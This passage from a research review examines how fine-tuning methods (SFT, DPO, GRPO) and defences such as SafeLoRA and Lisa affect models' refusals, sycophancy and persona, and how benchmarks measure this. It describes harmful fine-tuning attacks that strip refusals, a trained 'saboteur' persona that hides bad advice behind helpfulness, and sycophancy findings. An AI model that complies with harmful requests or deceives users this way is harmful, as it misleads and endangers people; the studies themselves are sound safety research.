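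Fraser and colleagues conclude that new content, rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning, causes the safety loss. This is plausible, but a model that trains on its own answers has very little to learn. The two runs therefore also differ in how much training changed the model overall, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of new content.

Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service may add protections. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's interface, it complied with harmful requests less often than the original model did. They suspect that OpenAI applies extra safety measures during or after training. If so, a comparison of safety loss between a hosted model and an open one would include the effect of those measures.

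### Defences that teach the model very little

Researchers have proposed many ways to fine-tune a model without losing its refusals. The simplest way to keep refusals is to change the model as little as possible, so a defence can appear to work well if the evaluation doesn't also measure what the model learned from fine-tuning.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, report both numbers for a range of defences. They first trained each model on safe answers, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on 1,000 examples, half from the new task and half harmful questions with harmful answers. This is a deliberate attack, not harmless fine-tuning. They measured harm as the share of 700 harmful prompts for which an automatic classifier flagged the model's response. The table shows the results for Qwen-3.5-4B on GSM8K, with scores in per cent and changes from the starting model in percentage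 points.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Gain | Harmful responses | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.0 | – | 35.0 | – |
| Plain SFT | 63.3 | 46.3 | 63.7 | 28.7 |
| SafeGrad | 54.2 | 37.2 | 49.5 | 14.5 |
| Lisa | 29.0 | 12.0 | 53.2 | 18.2 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab's method | 26.7 | 9.7 | 36.0 | 1.0 |
| AsFT | 13.8 | −3.2 | 34.8 | −0.2 |
| SafeLoRA | 13.5 | −3.5 | 35.8 | 0.8 |

SafeLoRA takes the finished LoRA update and, in selected layers, keeps only the part that lies along the directions in which safety training changed the model. It has one of the best harm scores of the defences in the table, but the resulting model answered about seven fewer questions out of 200 correctly than the starting model, a difference within the noise of so small a test. SafeLoRA kept the model safe by removing what it had learned in fine-tuning. AsFT, which penalises LoRA updates that stray from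 the safety direction, did the same. Entesari and Fazlyab point this out themselves and describe the apparent safety of such methods as degradation of the model.

The pattern is the same when fewer harmful examples are mixed in. With only 5 per cent harmful examples, plain SFT scored 66.5 per cent on GSM8K with 47.0 per cent harmful responses, while SafeLoRA scored 14.7 per cent with 35.4 per cent harmful responses.

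Their own method tracks the model's loss on 5,000 safe answers and aims to keep the share whose loss has risen by more than 0.1 since before fine-tuning below 5 per cent. If an update would break this limit, the method changes the update just enough to respect it. A limit on the average rise would be weaker. If the loss rises by 1 on five of 100 answers and doesn't change on the rest, the average rise is only 0.05, even though the model may now fail on those five.

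This method appears to be the only one in the table that learned something without losing safety, but its gain of 9.7 points had a standard deviation of 11 points over three seeds. The result with 5 per cent harmful data is firmer, with a gain of 22.5 points and a rise in harm of 3.6. The table has no plain SFT run with a similarly small gain. Entesari and Fazlyab trained every method for 20 epochs at one learning rate, so we don't know how much safety plain SFT would have lost if they had stopped it at a gain of 10 points.

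On Llama 3.1 8B, plain SFT and SafeGrad made about the same gains on GSM8K, reaching 35.5 and 35.8 per cent. SafeGrad compares each update with the update that would keep the model safe and removes the part that conflicts. Harmful responses rose by 10.8 points with SFT and 3.8 with SafeGrad, which is good evidence that SafeGrad protects safety and doesn't just slow learning. However, the starting model already gave harmful responses to 78.6 per cent of the prompts, so there was little room for it to become less safe.

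With Qwen-3.5-9B, plain SFT gained only 5 points on GSM8K, while Lisa, which alternates between the new task and safety training, gained 27 and lost less safety. The single SFT recipe probably suited the larger model badly, so a defence could beat this baseline without being very effective.

Easy tasks hide how much a defence limits learning. Entesari and Fazlyab also trained Qwen-3.5-4B to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, which it could already do with 94.0 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 95.2 per cent with SafeLoRA and 97.3 with plain SFT, a difference of about four reviews in 200. The rate of harmful responses rose by 1.3 points with SafeLoRA and 19.6 with SFT, so SafeLoRA seems to protect the model with little loss of accuracy.

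### A DPO result at two learning rates

Even when a safety difference is real, its size in points can depend on the training recipe. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) compared copies of a partly pretrained OLMo 2 model, with about one billion weights, that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of their pretraining. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages and another on harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. After identical SFT, the two refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate, 89.5 per cent for the web copy and 88.2 for the safety copy.

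DPO at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ lowered the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0. At 2 × 10⁻⁷, both refusal rates fell less. Lu and colleagues report that the safety copy still lost less than the web copy, but they also describe the final refusal rates as close, which suggests that the gap was much smaller in points. A researcher who had tested only the lower learning rate and looked only at the final models might have seen no difference worth reporting.

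The result was similar with preference data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on the answers of two models. DPO had only about 160 updates on this data instead of 469, and the web copy lost 9.1 points while the safety copy lost 6.8. In both cases the safety copy lost about three quarters as much as the web copy, but the gap shrank from 8.2 points to 2.3. Comparing methods by the gap in points would thus make the safety copy's advantage look more than three times as large in the run with 469 updates.

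### How much the scores vary by chance

Fraser and colleagues measured how much safety scores move when only minor training details change. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on equal numbers of Dolly and Alpaca examples, five times each with different random seeds, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs. They then gave every model 440 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a test covering 44 kinds of harm, and had another model judge whether it complied.

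Fine-tuning raised the harmful compliance rate substantially in every case, so the basic finding of 2023 was not due to noise. But the exact rate varied. In the most extreme case, the same recipe gave 73 per cent with one seed and 82 per cent with another. Results also varied between repeated tests of the same model, because it picked its words partly at random, and they varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned model scolded the user for asking it to insult foreign students, then wrote the insults when given the same request again.

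These numbers give a rough idea of how far apart two equally safe methods can score by chance. If five runs spread over 9 points, their standard deviation is probably about 4 points. Training one model with each method would then produce a gap of more than 11 points about one time in twenty. With five seeds per method, the equivalent gap is about 5 points. Fraser and colleagues picked out this case as the most extreme, so noise is usually smaller. If the standard deviation were 2 points, single runs would differ by more than about 5 points one time in twenty.

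Wang and colleagues' 57-point difference between learning rates is far too large to be noise of this kind, and so is the 28-point gap between SafeLoRA and plain SFT on GSM8K. But gaps of a few points between defences could be noise. On the film reviews, Lisa had 48.9 per cent harmful responses and plain SFT 54.6, with standard deviations of 5.1 and 4.2 over three seeds, so the data don't show that Lisa was safer on this task.

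Chance may also explain why studies disagree about how training length affects harmfulness. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported a small decrease in harmfulness between one and five epochs, while Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that it generally increased with more epochs. In Fraser and colleagues' four combinations of model and data, harmfulness either rose or stayed at its raised level. The studies used different models and training recipes, so the disagreement could be real, but a small decrease in a single run is weak evidence that longer training reduces harmfulness.

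Studies also differ in temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Benchmark developers have used temperatures from 0.01 to 1. At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable token. Fraser and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the fine-tuned Llama models more harmful on average and made no clear difference for Mistral. The ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who tested only one Llama model could have found the opposite.

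### The judge and the choice of test

Most studies use an automatic judge because they have thousands of answers to score, and the judge makes mistakes. The judge that Fraser and colleagues used agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If half the answers were refusals, the judge and the humans would have disagreed on about one answer in ten.

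Such errors partly cancel when the same judge scores both models, but not if fine-tuning changes the style of the answers. Paramkusham, for example, counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I can't", but an early version of the scoring program recognised only straight apostrophes and missed refusals with curly ones. This inflated the harmful compliance rate of Llama 3.2 1B several times over, so its safety appeared to collapse when it hadn't. After the correction, ordinary fine-tuning raised the harmful compliance rate of the safety-trained models by only 3.3 points on average.

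Keyword counts can still be reliable if researchers check them. Lu and colleagues rescored their models' answers with WildGuard, which classifies answers by meaning, and the results matched their keyword list on 97 to 99 per cent of answers. The safety copy's advantage was 9.3 points by keywords and 8.2 by WildGuard. But when they used WildGuard to measure how harmful the answers were, instead of how many were refusals, the two copies hardly differed.

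A small model may fail to refuse a harmful request and still be harmless because its answer is useless. In one of Fraser and colleagues' examples, a user asked for insults to use against a relative. The fine-tuned Llama model replied with a vague sentence about the economy, which the judge counted as compliance, while Mistral wrote actual insults. Similarly, after Guan and colleagues trained a model on very short answers, it answered harmful questions with a word or two. A method that makes models comply but also makes them less capable could therefore look worse on a refusal test and better on a test of harm.

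Changing the set of harmful requests can also reverse a ranking. Wang and colleagues compared their risk score with LARF, an older method that picks out risky examples by their effect on the model's internal activations. For each method, they trained Qwen3-8B on the 1,000 Dolly examples it ranked riskiest. The training recipe and the judge were the same for both. The table gives the harmful compliance rate on three tests.

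| Training examples | CategoricalHarmfulQA | AdvBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked riskiest by LARF | 84.2 | 50.2 | 54.1 |
| Ranked riskiest by Wang and colleagues | 71.3 | 73.7 | 82.8 |

On the first test, LARF's examples did 13 points more damage. On the other two, they did 24 and 29 points less. A paper that used only one of these tests would give a clear answer about which examples are more dangerous, but the answer would depend on the test.

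### SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning at equal gains

No published study appears to compare SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on refusals at matched gains on the same task. In one comparison of other methods, *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) tested 235 fine-tuned versions of four models. They found that LoRA and IA3, which rescales the model's internal signals, were generally safer than methods that train extra vectors placed before the prompt. Safety also depended heavily on the original model. Llama 3 8B was fairly stable, while Gemma 7B had the steepest loss. A ranking by safety alone can't show whether a method protects refusals or simply changes the model less.

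Lu and colleagues come close to comparing DPO with GRPO, because they applied both to the same SFT model. In the web copy, GRPO training on two arithmetic tasks lowered the refusal rate by 16.9 and 18.2 points. DPO lowered it by 32.2 points with the larger preference dataset and 9.1 with the smaller one. GRPO therefore looks much safer than the first DPO run and much more damaging than the second. Comparing the gains doesn't settle this, because they have no common scale: GRPO raised accuracy on arithmetic, while DPO trained the model to prefer more helpful answers.

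The re-runs by Joshi and colleagues include pairs of SFT and GRPO runs with similar gains, but the drops they report are averages over refusals and abilities, which could hide a fall in refusals. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models with SFT, GRPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO, on the same science questions. This kind of experiment could answer the question for all three methods, but they didn't test refusals.

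## How much of a model's character do the tests measure?

Even a comparison that matched the methods' gains exactly and counted refusals carefully would miss most of an assistant's character. A model can keep refusing dangerous requests while becoming more flattering, colder, or less willing to admit what it doesn't know. Whether the main comparisons of fine-tuning methods would detect these changes depends on which tests they use.

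| Test | What it measures | Shenfeld and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | Yes | No | Yes |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | Yes | No | Yes |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | Yes | No | Yes |
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
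| Code | Writing short programs | Yes | No | Yes |
| MATH | Solving mathematics problems | No | Yes | Yes |
| Countdown | Arithmetic puzzles | No | Yes | No |
| WildJailbreak | Resisting disguised harmful requests | No | Yes | Yes |
| WildGuardTest | Refusing harmful requests | No | Yes | Yes |

None of these tests measures a model's values, its tone or how it describes itself. TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring honesty, but it checks whether a model prefers a true statement to a popular false one, not whether it admits ignorance or keeps a right answer when the user objects.

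Chen and colleagues also ran AlpacaEval, the test of conversation described earlier. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B won 36.5 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-4. After SFT it won 22.5 per cent when the new task was IFEval, 19.9 for MMLU and 0.4 for Countdown. After reinforcement learning it won between 34.6 and 36.0 per cent. A win rate would probably fall if the answers became rude, but also if they became shorter, wrong or badly laid out. The drop after SFT therefore shows that conversation got worse, but not whether the persona changed.

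### What the safety tests score

For WildJailbreak (2,210 prompts) and WildGuardTest (1,725 prompts), the model responds to each prompt, the WildGuard classifier judges the response, and the scoring program compares the verdict with the dataset's label. If a set includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, refusing them counts as an error, so the score can in principle reflect excessive refusal.

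A single percentage can't distinguish answering harmful prompts from refusing harmless ones. Suppose a test has 800 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones. One model refuses 600 of the harmful prompts and answers all the harmless ones, and another refuses everything. Both score 80 per cent. If fine-tuning turned the first model into the second, the measured safety loss would be zero, even though the model would now refuse innocent questions about poisons. Separate rates for harmful and harmless prompts would reveal the change.

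The scores also don't measure how a model refuses, so they wouldn't show the difference between the original Llama and its sarcastic and poetic versions.

### What an average hides

Joshi and colleagues publish every test score for the recipes they selected, so readers can see what goes into the average. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on tool use.

| Test | Original model | SFT | SDFT |
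|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 71.76 | 71.51 | 71.50 |
| HellaSwag | 61.99 | 60.49 | 61.18 |
| WinoGrande | 70.96 | 72.93 | 73.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 47.86 | 42.06 | 46.96 |
| IFEval | 73.26 | 65.83 | 60.59 |
| Code | 60.09 | 58.48 | 63.75 |
| MATH | 72.26 | 69.41 | 70.96 |
| WildJailbreak | 21.54 | 17.63 | 15.78 |
| WildGuardTest | 77.22 | 73.76 | 74.34 |
| Average | 61.88 | 59.12 | 59.78 |

SDFT is ahead by 0.66 points on average, mostly because it leads by about 5 points on both code and TruthfulQA. Without those two tests, SFT would be ahead by 0.6 points. SFT did better on IFEval and WildJailbreak, so a developer worried about jailbreaks could reasonably prefer SFT based on the same runs. Both methods gained 28.5 points on tool use, so SDFT's larger losses can't be explained by it having learned more.

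The 1.85-point gap on WildJailbreak is small enough to be ordinary noise in safety scores. But SDFT also trailed SFT on the science task, 13.4 to 18.0, and on both tasks with the 14B model, by 5.9 and 3.4 points. SDFT was ahead only on the bar exam, by 1.1 points at 7B and 1.5 at 14B. The pattern is consistent enough to take seriously, although the selected recipes also differ in learning rate and batch size.

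An unrelated improvement can also offset a loss in an average. After SFT on science, the 14B model's code score rose by 8.2 points and its WildJailbreak score fell by 7.9. These changes nearly cancelled, so they contributed almost nothing to the reported drop of 1.3 points.

WildJailbreak has little influence on the average drop because the original 7B model scores only 21.5 per cent on it. A fall to zero would add only 2.4 points to the average drop. After SFT on the bar exam, the score fell by half, to 10.7 per cent. A fall from 77 to 66 per cent on WildGuardTest would count about the same in the average, though it would mean something quite different to a user.

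### Written answers and multiple choice

The answer format affects how far a model's score drops as much as the test's subject does. On HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, the model chooses among fixed options. On IFEval, code, mathematics and the two safety sets, it writes a response, which a program or another model then scores. At the highest learning rate that Joshi and colleagues tried, scores fell far more on the written tests than on the multiple-choice ones.

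The three main comparisons mix these formats in different proportions. Shenfeld and colleagues use four multiple-choice tests and two written ones, while Joshi and colleagues use four multiple-choice tests and five written ones. Chen and colleagues use only written tests, because their version of MMLU asks the model to reason about the question before choosing an option. If fine-tuning lowered a model's score by 30 points on every written test and 5 on every multiple-choice test, the same model's average drop would be about 13 points on the first suite, 19 on the second and 30 on the third.

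A model's character appears almost entirely in the text it writes, so a study that relies on multiple-choice questions uses the tests least likely to detect a change in character.

### Lost ability or changed habits

The gap between formats may arise because fine-tuning changed how the model answers without removing what it had learned before. For example, the model may now stop early or copy the layout of its training examples. The existing scores can't show whether this is true, because MMLU and MATH test different abilities as well as different formats. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both formats.

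Shenfeld and colleagues instead recorded how each model internally represented random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new task. For each model, they identified which paragraphs it represented as similar to each other, then compared that pattern with the original model's on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. They chose SFT and reinforcement learning models with similar accuracy on the new task. The reinforcement learning model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56.

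If SFT had taught only a new answer format, the model would probably represent encyclopedia text much as before, so 0.56 suggests a deeper change. But a model's representations can change without it losing an ability. In the same study's digit-sorting network, changes in activations accounted for only about half of the variation in forgetting. The training recipe could also explain part of the gap, since Rofin and colleagues found that higher learning rates rotate a model's features further for the same loss.

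The distinction between style and ability may be too sharp. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* analyses a simple model that answers with a single token, where several tokens express the same meaning, as "4" and "four" do. The model scores each token by adding a part for its meaning and a part for its style, then gives the token with the highest score.

Suppose a model has six ways to say yes and six to say no, and on some old question the right answer, no, has a meaning score of 1.0 and yes has 0. The teacher on a new task strongly prefers one wording of yes. Training raises that wording's style score on the old question by 1.5 and lowers the other five by 0.3 each, while the style score of the top wording of no rises by only 0.2. The best yes now scores 1.5 and the best no 1.2, so the model gives the wrong answer even though the meaning scores haven't changed.

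The paper proves that SFT can cause errors on a perfectly learned old task this way, even if every example answer is correct, while reinforcement learning that rewards only the meaning causes none. The proof requires the teacher's style preference to be stronger for one meaning than for the other, and it covers a limited stretch of training. With small enough steps, SFT's errors eventually disappear. In simulations over eight tasks, the difference between the methods vanished when the teacher had no style preference and sampling noise was averaged out. The model is linear and has fixed inputs, so the results show that learning a style can damage meaning, but not how often this happens in a language model.

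Some evidence suggests that a model's underlying ability to be honest survives fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that SFT on a question-answering dataset made a model much more likely to invent answers to questions it couldn't answer. After only 60 updates on examples of honest answers, its honesty had largely recovered. The internal signals that separate what the model knows from what it doesn't were also still readable, so the paper concludes that SFT had impaired the expression of this awareness but not the awareness itself. The internal signals are stronger evidence than the quick recovery, which proves little alone because a few updates can change a model's behavior substantially. In the experiment by Qi, Panda and colleagues, six updates were enough to remove most of Llama 2's refusals.

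A trait can also fade faster from a model's answers than from its internals. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) passed a trait down a chain of ten models, each trained from the one before. It measured the trait with a keyword search of the answers and with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the trait from internal activations. Between the first and tenth generations, the share of answers showing the trait fell from 56 to 21 per cent. The probe's reading fell less, ending at 56 to 58 per cent of the first teacher's value. Testing only the answers could therefore make a trait seem mostly gone, whether the developer wanted to keep it or remove it.

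### Can a few tests stand in for the rest?

The best counterargument is that scores on different tests usually drop together, so measuring a few of them is enough. Joshi and colleagues found strong correlations between most of their nine tests across the recipes in their science sweep. They then chose recipes using each of the 84 possible sets of three tests, and 23 of those sets gave the same result as all nine tests for both SFT and SDFT.

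From these 23 sets they chose one, MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest, and applied it to the other two tasks. It led to the same recipes as the full suite for both methods. Of the 23 sets, 12 matched the full suite on both tasks, and the worst of the others lost less than 1.4 points of gain minus drop. The same three tests also worked for the 14B model.

The experiment counted a choice as correct if it matched the one made using the full nine-test average. It therefore shows that part of the suite can replace the whole, but not that nine tests, or three, can stand in for traits outside it. Even selecting by all nine tests led to the recipe that halved the WildJailbreak score for SFT on the bar exam, while traits that nobody measures have no weight in the average.

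The correlations also come from runs with different training settings. A very high learning rate damages everything, which is enough to make almost any two tests' scores correlate across a sweep. Scores can diverge among the mild runs that a careful researcher would keep, and between methods, as IFEval and TruthfulQA scores did when models were trained on tool use with SFT and SDFT.

A more direct check is to change a model's character on purpose and see whether its scores on ability tests change. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to adopt 11 personas, including a "loving" one and a saboteur that hides bad advice behind a helpful manner. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each persona, used DPO to teach the behaviour, and then ran SFT on text in which the model reflected on its character or talked to itself. The table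 gives average scores on five multiple-choice tests: TruthfulQA, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, MMLU and the ARC Challenge, a set of science questions.

| Model | Original | Loving | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.2 | 59.9 | 51.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.3 | 62.3 | 57.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.0 | 56.6 | 51.5 |

The loving persona lowered the average by 1.3 points for Llama and raised it for the other two models, so a typical forgetting study would have concluded that the models had barely changed. The saboteur persona is more worrying because it lowered Qwen's average by 3.9 points, nearly all of it from a drop on TruthfulQA from 54.7 to 35.6. SDFT had a larger drop on the bar exam, 5.4 points, though on a different set of tests.

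Llama's 10-point fall shows that a change of character can lower scores on ability tests. Maiya and colleagues attribute the fall to the saboteur's instructions, which asked for subtly wrong answers that a test of facts will catch. Such a test would detect much less of a persona that was only cold or overly eager to please. Written tests might have detected more.

### Measuring a persona directly

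Maiya and colleagues measure which traits a model chooses to show, rather than asking it to describe itself. They cite evidence that such self-reports match people's impressions of an assistant only weakly. In their test, the system prompt names two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells the model to adopt one without revealing its choice. The model then answers an ordinary user's message, and another model judges which trait it picked. They use 25,000 such choices to calculate an Elo score for each trait, the kind of rating chess players get from their games.

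The scores show changes that the benchmarks don't. The three models' trait rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before character training and 0.87 after all three learned the loving persona. The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise the 11 personas and checked whether the models stayed in character when told to drop any role-play. The character-trained models generally stayed in character more reliably than models given a persona through a system prompt.

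Maiya and colleagues did not fine-tune these models on a new task, but their method would suit that experiment well. A researcher could compute the trait scores before and after SFT and GRPO runs with equal gains, then compare how far the rankings shifted. The weak point is the judge, another language model, which may apply its own standard for what counts as "supportive".

Another option is to use persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes earlier work that used them to track traits during fine-tuning and found larger shifts when the training data resembled the trait. Because this method uses activations, it might also detect traits that a model no longer expresses.

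### Values after later fine-tuning

Seawell and colleagues ran the kind of experiment the main comparisons lack. They took a Llama 3.1 8B model already trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals, then trained it further with SFT or GRPO, on either general assistant prompts or programming. A judge model scored the resulting models' answers to 30 English questions from ANIMA, a test of moral reasoning about animals.

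| Later training | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2 |
| SFT, general assistant data | 35.7 |
| SFT, programming | 65.2 |
| GRPO, general assistant data | 15.4 |
| GRPO, programming | 30.3 |

One question came from a farmer considering culling wild horses. The answer from the model trained with SFT on assistant data covered permits and the cost per animal, and scored zero. The answer from the model trained on programming also presented culling as an option but added fertility control, rehoming and the ethical difficulties, and scored 100 per cent. Neither model refused or gave a harmful answer in the usual sense, so the standard safety tests would not have flagged either answer.

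GRPO did worse than SFT on both kinds of data, the reverse of the usual finding for abilities. Seawell and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning changing a model more per example, since GRPO used 1,500 prompts and SFT used 5,000. But with a batch size of 4, GRPO made about 375 updates, more than the 313 or so in one epoch of SFT. The learning rates and assistant datasets also differed. The paper doesn't report gains on the new tasks, so the GRPO models may simply have learned more.

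A more interesting difference is that the comparisons favouring GRPO rewarded correct answers regardless of manner. Here, reward models trained on human preferences scored the whole response, and they could easily have favoured answers that didn't raise animal welfare unasked. GRPO's reputation for preserving a model may depend on using rewards that don't measure character.

Some of the loss may not be a loss of values. On ANIMA's control questions, the model trained with SFT on assistant data scored 22 per cent, against 56 for the starting model, which suggests that it had become worse in general. Tests like these can also be unstable. On 67 English questions about broader moral reasoning, the model trained on programming data outscored the one trained on assistant data by 25.5 points in one evaluation and by 2.8 in another. The different numbers of repeats (five and three) can't easily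 explain a change that large. The compassion gap was steadier, at 29.5 points and 32.1 in a repeat.

### Sycophancy, opinions and staying in character

Studies of sycophancy disagree about which training method causes it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it at successive stages in the training of three open model families. SFT generally caused the largest single increase, and preference training added little. For OLMo 3, though, SFT added 8.0 points to the overall sycophancy score, DPO added 2.2, and the final stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, added 11.7. Even if reinforcement learning preserves a model's abilities, it can evidently still change this trait.

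These figures describe stages of a pipeline, each with its own data and starting model, so they can't rank the methods. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison between DPO and further SFT on the preferred answers from the same dataset, starting both from one OLMo 3 SFT checkpoint. SFT increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, and six other methods that learn from good and bad examples increased it at least as much as DPO. DPO therefore looks harmless in one study and worse than SFT in the other. But the studies use different starting models and measures of sycophancy, and neither controls for how much each method learned.

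The content of the training data confounds comparisons of opinions just as strongly. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that SFT largely settles the stances a model takes, and that preference training on widely used datasets hardly changes them afterwards. This is because the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets express much the same values. When the researchers built pairs whose answers differed widely in values, preference training did override the stances set by SFT. A study using the ordinary datasets could therefore conclude that DPO preserves values, when the lack of change came from the data.

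*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) gave models 16 personas through the system prompt, including scientists, job roles and character traits. Models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers performed more evenly across the personas, which is good for solving problems. But this training can also make models less faithful to a character they have been asked to play. An ability test would record the more even performance as a benefit and miss any loss of faithfulness to the character.

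A few studies measure traits after further training, with varying controls. Prashant and colleagues tested truthfulness, detection of invented facts and the accuracy of stated confidence on Qwen3-4B. They also reported accuracy on the new task, which shows how much each method learned. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) trained a model on beneficial traits with reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned it to give bad health advice. Its scores on three broader tests of alignment fell by 0.07 to 0.16, less than those of a model without the trait training. The paper acknowledges that the comparison model had also had less training overall, so extra reinforcement learning of any kind might have had the same effect.

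None of these studies compares methods at equal gains on the new task. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) show why that matters in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They fine-tuned models to show a persona, such as unsafe behaviour, in one domain, and measured how often it appeared there and elsewhere. They converted both rates to probits, which are positions on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The converted rates fell close to a straight line across learning rates, training lengths and weight decay settings, and much the same line fitted Qwen and Llama models.

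Suppose, for example, that the probit of the persona's rate outside the domain is 0.8 times the probit of its rate inside, minus 1. A model that shows the persona 50 per cent of the time inside the domain will then show it 16 per cent of the time outside, and a model that shows it 84 per cent of the time inside will show it about 42 per cent of the time outside. Lowering the learning rate moves the model back down this line, so the persona spreads less mainly because the model has learned less of it.

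Training only the later layers on unsafe behaviour did change the slope. If the slope in the example were 0.4 instead of 0.8, the model that shows the persona 84 per cent of the time inside the training domain would show it 27 per cent of the time elsewhere, which is a real difference at equal learning. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how a newly taught persona spreads, not how an existing one weakens during training on chemistry or tool use. The same plot would work for that question too, with the gain on the new task on one axis and the change in the old persona on the other.
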